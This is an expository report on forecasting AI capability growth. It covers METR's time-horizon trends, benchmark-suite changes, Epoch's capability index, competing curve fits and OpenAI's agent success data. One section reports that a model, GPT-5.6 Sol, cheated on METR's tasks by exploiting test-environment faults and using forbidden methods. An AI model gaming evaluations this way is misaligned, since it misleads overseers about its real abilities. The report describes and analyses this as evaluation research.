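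METR first gave GPT-5, for example, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the online forum LessWrong. Since σ(1.386) is 0.8, β × log(137/25) in the formula must equal 1.386. With logarithms to base 2, the two horizons are 2.45 doublings apart, so β is about 0.57. The curve then predicts success on 89% of 10-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

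For 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A government that cares about reliability, for example in medical software, should consider how much shorter a model's horizon becomes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

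A model's success rate on an individual task can also differ from its average. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which tasks the model can do at all, and rerunning the model on a task it failed will not always help.

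To find the trend, METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

log₂ h = a + s × (release date)

The slope s is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/s. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the data up to March 2025, but an exponential curve fitted better.

### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish well within two hours or keep working long afterwards. The task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

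METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a freelance contractor or a recent hire. Someone who knows the code well would often finish sooner. The tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and answers that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and METR later found that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

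The figures apply to software work. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A forecaster might reasonably apply the growth rate to another field, but would need a separate measurement of that field's current horizon.

### How the trend depends on the tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat too easily. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times under both suites.

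| Models included | First suite (170 tasks) | Version 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and carried over their old results. The other two rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. On the new suite, the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. Comparing just these two models, which OpenAI released 877 days apart, gives a doubling time of 188 days on the old suite and 148 on the new one.

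METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The change in testing software had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software.

These differences become large when someone extends the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. Two years later, the horizon would be about 70 hours if it doubles every 196 days, 250 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 1,570 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Those are a little under two weeks, about six weeks and about nine months of full-time work. A law on autonomous software agents could need quite different provisions in each case, and METR obtained all three doubling times from the same set of measurements.

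### Uncertainty at the frontier

METR's estimates are least precise for the newest models. Estimating a model's time horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it cannot. A very capable model solves nearly every task in the suite, and the few it fails are not enough to show how far its ability extends. METR's estimates therefore become more uncertain as models approach the limit of the suite, whereas MMLU scores bunched together near the maximum.

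| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and appeared to double the previous record in about two months. The interval around its estimate is so wide that the jump may have been partly a statistical accident. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours. When METR published an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

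Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the latest horizons literally.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. If the length of the tasks models can handle grows tenfold each year, the cost of each human attempt at a suitable new task will too. Researchers will probably have to guess how long more and more of the tasks take people instead of timing them.

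Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the individual horizons. If every recorded time is too short by the same factor k, each horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line down by log k without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only if the errors differ between short tasks and long ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's data to test how much errors in the human completion times affect the results. The original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3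 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, who would finish them faster than typical experts. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and progress is faster than the chart indicates. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

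### When models cheat

Another problem arises when a model gets the right answer in the wrong way. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the instructions ruled out. Its estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

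- about 11 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- about 71 hours if METR discarded them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The lowest and highest figures differ by more than a year of progress at any of the recent doubling times. None of the ways of counting the cheating attempts is obviously right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids that question, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement.

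METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to reach a safety judgement quickly, but a forecaster cannot use the judgement as fresh evidence that the trend has continued. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review the published evaluation, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

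### The November 2026 update

METR had known for some time that it needed harder tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

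The horizon is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). This is between the doubling times that Version 1.1 gave for models released since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Adding longer tasks has not revealed a slowdown in the kind of work that METR has always tested.

The results are weaker where a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

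Models have also improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But these ratings can't be used to measure a doubling time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

This gap matters for any forecast of AI research because writing and testing code is only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also have to choose promising questions and notice when an experiment has failed to answer them. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these judgements than to code. The horizon measures coding well. According to MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress in coding carries over to research judgement, and experts disagree about how to interpret the difference in performance.

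### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI took another approach to saturation. It uses existing tests and estimates how difficult each one is from the results of models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the resulting index (ECI) as a single capability scale for comparing models over time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose estimate of algorithmic progress came up earlier, sets out the statistical model behind the index:

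score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ is the same as in METR's curve. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability.

As a simplified example of how the joining works, suppose that α is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and set the old test's difficulty to zero. Model A scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. It scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must also be 2. Model B has taken only the new test and scores 73%. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1 above the test's difficulty, or 3. Both models are now on one scale, even though B never took the old test. B's expected score on that test is 95%.

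The real calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the current index uses 41 benchmarks. The researchers fixed one older benchmark, WinoGrande, as a reference point, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, would fit the data equally well.

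The formula also helps explain why tests saturate so quickly. A score rises from 10% to 90% as capability increases by 4.4/α units. Frontier capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year when the paper appeared in 2025. At that rate, a benchmark with an α of 4 would go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in two years, and one with an α of 8 in one year. A test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions has a lower α and stays useful for longer, though it separates similar models less clearly.

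The method is weaker on new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and a score close to zero gives little information about how difficult a test is. The researchers think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests.

### Current index scores and the rate of change

The published ECI uses a different scale from the paper's, with much larger numbers. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026 two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees when Epoch tried them on real tasks.

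The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training improved by only six points a year. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 137, so GPT-6 Astra's 166 two years later is close to the 165 expected at that rate. The 90% interval for o1-mini was about five points wide, or roughly four months of progress. If the intervals for current models are similar, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 may not reflect a real difference in ability.

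In an analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about eight points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. The estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the change is less certain than the recent rate.

The acceleration may not extend to every ability. Epoch AI found it in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The index's recent growth may therefore largely reflect subjects in which developers can check answers automatically, which is also a limitation of METR's main chart.

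A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. GPT-6 Astra holds the record on a version of the index limited to mathematics, with a score of 170, but it scores 164 on the software version, below Fable 5.1's 167. The original paper found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A safety agency worried about one ability, such as hacking, needs a measure of that ability as well as the general index.

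### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

The ECI has been rising in a straight line while METR's horizon has been rising exponentially. The two records are compatible. The Rosetta Stone researchers compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that this formula fitted fairly well (R² = 0.85), with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding a fixed amount to C therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Models gained 0.55 units each year, which corresponds to horizons becoming 7.6 times as long, or doubling about every four months. That agrees well with METR's own figures, but it is not an independent check because METR's data went into the formula.

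Whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure gives a proper scale of AI capability. Unlike one more degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, one more point on a benchmark need not always be the same increase in ability. A jump from 160 to 165 on the ECI might bring a much greater change in what models can do than a jump from 140 to 145, or a smaller one.

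This objection weakens claims that AI is "speeding up" or "slowing down" in some absolute sense. It matters less for forecasts about the measure itself. A prediction that models will complete 40-hour software tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong whatever the true shape of progress. The index is harder to use for such forecasts, because a score of 180 has no obvious practical meaning until someone connects it to actual tasks. It is still useful for comparing rates of progress, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic tracks its own progress with an internal version.

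### An audit of the measurements

Forecasters often want to connect a model's ability to the computing power that produced it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (August 2026), Costa audited 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with open weights, to check whether the public record was good enough for this.

Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Compute estimates existed for all the open-weight systems but for only eight of the closed ones, and for none of the closed models released in 2026. METR horizons existed for 26 systems, all of them closed. A forecaster can fit a line to the seven systems but cannot use it to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning. The gaps also depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they are not random. Any forecast that uses projected compute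 to predict time horizons is therefore based on very few, old frontier models.

Costa also examined the effect of changing the benchmark by comparing the logarithms of the horizons of seven models measured on both of METR's suites. If the new suite had changed every horizon by the same factor, the slope of the relationship would have been 1. It was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so one doubling on the first suite counts as about 1.2 doublings on the second. This is close to the ratio between METR's own doubling times since 2023, which fell from 165 days on the first suite to 131 on the second. Much of the apparent acceleration between the two versions probably came from the change of tasks.

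The estimate is rough because it uses only seven models. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the slope would require about 31 models in common. The comparison also treats the old horizons as exact, though they were not. For MMLU and a harder version called MMLU-Pro, the slope among six models ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on the mathematical scale used for the scores.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's Version 1.1 programme, and only six had appeared in peer-reviewed publications. METR's measurements all share the same tasks, software and rules on cheating, so an error in any of these could affect all of them. This makes them much weaker evidence than 52 measurements from independent groups. Costa chose the 62 systems, and the percentages would differ in a complete census.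 Even so, forecasters will struggle to find a second long record of task lengths to compare with METR's.

Costa proposes, among other remedies, a fixed panel of open-weight models for testers to rerun whenever a benchmark changes. When METR moved to Version 1.1, it could recalculate horizons for only 14 of its 33 earlier models, in part because some were no longer publicly available. A company can withdraw a closed model at any time, but anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can test it again years later. Such a panel would help researchers separate real progress from changes in the test, and a public body could maintain it without any company's permission.

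## Fitting curves to the same data: exponential, levelling off, or speeding up

METR's measurements show how quickly time horizons have grown so far. Forecasting from them means choosing a curve and extending it, but several kinds of curve fit the same data about equally well. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. On a faster-than-exponential curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

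### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve has the formula

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the growth rate, and t₀ is the turning point, where the curve begins to flatten. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so h is half of K. Long before t₀ that term is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and the formula is approximately K × e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential.

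The table compares an exponential that doubles every period with two logistic curves that start from the same value and grow at nearly the same rate.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

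After six periods, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 6% below the exponential. That gap is too small to detect in the data, because the error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January note on their limitations from METR (2026). The gap reaches a factor of two only after ten periods, when the logistic curve is already at its turning point.

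Estimating the ceiling from early data is even harder. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly, and calculates the ceiling from the reading after six periods. A reading of 58 gives a ceiling of about 610, 60 gives 945, 63 gives almost 4,000, and 64 gives no ceiling.

### The case for levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the strongest statistical case for a plateau. The paper, published in February 2026 by University of Pennsylvania researchers, fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had found that a logistic curve would not reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, until far in the future. The paper's curve reached it on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. That curve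 also fits the horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18.

They then proposed a reason for the shape. In their second model, a model's horizon is a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers what a model gains from pretraining and ordinary post-training. "Reasoning" counts only for models that developers have trained to reason step by step. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and each ability follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues' fit put the base curve's inflection point in November 2024 and projected that the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. On this account, base ability levelled off because scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning kept the total rising because new techniques tend to improve fastest soon after they are introduced.

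Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially until the first curve turns, grows more slowly after each turn, and levels off after the last. With three equal curves, for example, a quantity that doubled every 4 months would then double every 6 months, then every 12, and then stop growing. A forecaster with a few noisy points could easily mistake most of this for a single exponential. Someone who extends that exponential is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

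The theorem does not describe METR's record very well. It implies that doubling times should lengthen, but METR's have shortened since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the speed-up because, in it, reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning models appear.

Ge and colleagues aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. A later conference version, *Position*, keeps the argument and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

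METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and when data covers only the early part of the curve, small differences in that data can "yield wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is sound, but it applies equally to METR's own finding that the turning point was far away, because early data that cannot locate a ceiling cannot show that it is distant.

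### Testing the fit against later models

A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling, so the horizon at the June 2025 turning point implies a ceiling. On the suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the implied ceiling is about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

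METR had already measured a model above that limit. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, it published a horizon of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This result alone did not refute the curve, because its confidence interval, about 1.8 to 21 hours, included the limit. But in February 2026 METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5 hours. METR had changed its task suite by then, which raised one recent model's horizon by as much as 55%. Raising the limit by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, close to the bottom of that interval. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 11 hours even on METR's strictest count.

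The single logistic curve has clearly failed to predict where horizons were heading. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts it at the top of a list of S-curves that forecasters announced too early, ahead of years of official predictions that solar power growth was about to level off.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, giving the two only a few months to diverge. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found horizons doubling every 3.6 months. That counts against an early plateau, though a trend fitted over a longer period could hide a slowdown that has only just begun. Continued growth wouldn't necessarily disprove the model either, because its defenders could say that another breakthrough had added another S-curve. To make the model testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as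 a breakthrough.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The logistic curve fitted so well partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons.

Suppose a curve overestimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 20% and GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by 100%. In minutes, the errors are 35 and 5.4, so after squaring, the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error counts about 41 times as much as the GPT-4 error. In base-2 logarithms, the errors are 0.26 and 1, so after squaring, the GPT-4 error counts about 14 times as much as the other.

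A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest models. A logistic curve with the turning point and ceiling calculated above, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, would give GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds. That is too short by a factor of about 90, but the error is only about five minutes, so it adds little to the total error. The latest models' horizons had been growing by a roughly constant number of minutes per month, as they would in the middle of an S-curve.

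Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that typically comes within 5 minutes of the estimates is fitting noise. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds at most, as much weight as the latest model, so it could miss a recent bend in the trend if old models dominate the data.

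Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors is unfair, because the curves were fitted by minimising different quantities and theirs have more parameters. A fairer test is how well each curve predicts models that weren't used to fit it.

### Whether growth sped up in 2024

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date, scored their predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. A pair of straight lines on a logarithmic or similar scale did best on METR's horizons, Epoch's own capabilities index and a mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for models without reasoning training.

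Several accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test supports a change of pace in 2024 over a single steady trend, but because none of the eight curves had a ceiling, it doesn't show whether the faster pace will last.

An earlier test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the April 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, just short of the doubling that the researchers had chosen as their threshold. When they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. The April 2024 speed-up also came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so reasoning cannot fully explain it.

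Estimates of the new pace depend heavily on the start date. METR's doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. Earlier, in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Starting the fit at a recent date can also make a one-off jump look like faster steady growth. Suppose horizons double every seven months but also triple once, when a new technique arrives. Over a two-year period that includes the jump, they double about five times, with three and a half doublings from steady growth and one and a half from the jump. Someone who fits only those two years would calculate a doubling time of 4.8 months and extend it into a period with no such jump.

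*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that growth in time horizons had sped up from about threefold a year to about tenfold. It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. Reinforcement learning made up most training compute by October 2026, but METR's November measurements showed no slowdown, although the prediction also covers 2027.

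The speed-up looks less clear at an 80% success rate than at 50%. A reader of that essay pointed out that 80% horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, climb quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier slope after o3. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% but on or slightly below it at 80%. Noise may therefore have exaggerated some recent 50% horizons. However, the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent.

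The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated how hard each was for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, when the pace of progress seemed to change.

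This does not explain away the change. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason to assume that tasks longer than today's will get harder at the same steady rate.

The pace may since have changed a second time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate from METR's study inside Anthropic that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The study also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

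### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Their main argument is that an AI that could do anything a person can would complete tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. In its January note, METR calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but adds that there is little data on how much faster.

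A related argument is that long tasks all draw on the same general skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. One reader objected that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks cannot necessarily lead a large project for years.

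In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves to METR's data: an exponential, two that can grow faster, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates for models to reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
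| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| With a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and the quadratic differ by 10 months on the first date and by more than two and a half years on the second. The uncertainty is wider than these intervals because Moss treated the human completion times as exact. The power law could have curved towards slower or faster growth, and the fit curved towards faster growth, which is mild evidence against a gradual slowdown. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data gave no indication of when that date would be.

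The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts much of this disagreement into one number, d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. If inputs grow steadily and d is 0.92, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last. With a first doubling of four months, an endless series of doublings would take

4 / (1 − 0.92) = 50 months

so the horizon would become infinite in a little over four years. If d is 1, growth is exponential and this never happens. Changing d from 0.92 to 1 in the project's default settings moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045, according to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*.

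No one could quickly distinguish these two values of d using METR's measurements. With d at 0.92, horizons would grow 32-fold in 17 months, compared with 19-fold under exponential growth. That difference is within the usual factor-of-two error in the estimate for a single model.

One impressive release cannot settle the question either. Todd notes that a record could be a fluke or reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company cannot repeat. Suppose 11 models, evenly spaced over three years, follow a trend with a doubling time of 131 days. If the last one has twice the expected horizon, the fitted doubling time falls only to 124 days. Forecasters would need to see several such models in a row to be confident that the trend had changed.

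### One, two and five years ahead

The table shows the factor by which a time horizon would grow under four curves that forecasters could defend using METR's data. The logistic curve currently doubles every 110 days and reaches its inflection point in one year. The faster-than-exponential curve starts with a doubling time of 110 days and uses d = 0.92.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
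|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.5× | 12× | 13× |
| Exponential, 196-day doubling | 3.6× | 13× | 640× |
| Exponential, 110-day doubling | 10× | 100× | 100,000× |
| Faster than exponential | 13× | 540× | Infinite |

Over one year, the choice of curve makes a fairly modest difference. The highest forecast is less than four times the lowest, while the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. All four curves support a forecast that models will complete software tasks several times longer than those they can complete today.

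After two years the highest forecast is 45 times the lowest, so curve fitting no longer gives even the order of magnitude. A forecaster can still say that horizons will probably be at least ten times longer, but only if growth does not start levelling off within the next few months. After five years the forecast depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster chose.

The fitted curves also don't give the probability that the trend will break. Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who know nothing about the causes of a trend. This is the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s / (T + s) of ending within the next s years. If the AI trend is seven years old, the chance of a break is 13% within one year, 22% within two and 42% within five. If the relevant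 trend began in April 2024, the chances are about 27%, 43% and 65%. Better estimates require evidence about what drives the trend, such as how long developers can keep increasing computing power.

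## Observation of AI doing real work

METR's trend describes well-defined tasks whose answers a computer can check. Some companies and research groups have also recorded how AI performs in ordinary work, where instructions are often incomplete and a person decides whether the result is good enough. These records are shorter and less consistent than METR's, but closer to what governments care about.

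Critics of extrapolation tend to claim both that AI is less capable in practice than on tests and that it is improving more slowly in practice, but the two claims have different consequences for a forecast. If models can handle real tasks only 1/33 as long as test tasks, and both lengths double every 110 days, practice is about five doublings behind, so models reach a given task length in real work about 18 months after they reach it on tests. If the length of real tasks doubles only every 220 days, the delay keeps growing, because a tenfold gain that takes one year on tests takes two in practice.

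### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company analyses the records. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

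In November OpenAI published a second report, with an updated method and estimates of how often agents finish tasks without human help. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the October figures, such an intern still fails about two-thirds of the time on tasks of roughly a working day unless someone helps.

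Better models may not explain all of the rise since March, because researchers could have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have become better at choosing suitable work. The rise could also understate how much the models improved, if researchers who trusted the agents more gave them harder tasks of the same length.

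Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

Researchers found the agents valuable despite these failure rates. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of labour if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The Rundown AI reports that researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

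### The gap between forecasts and company data

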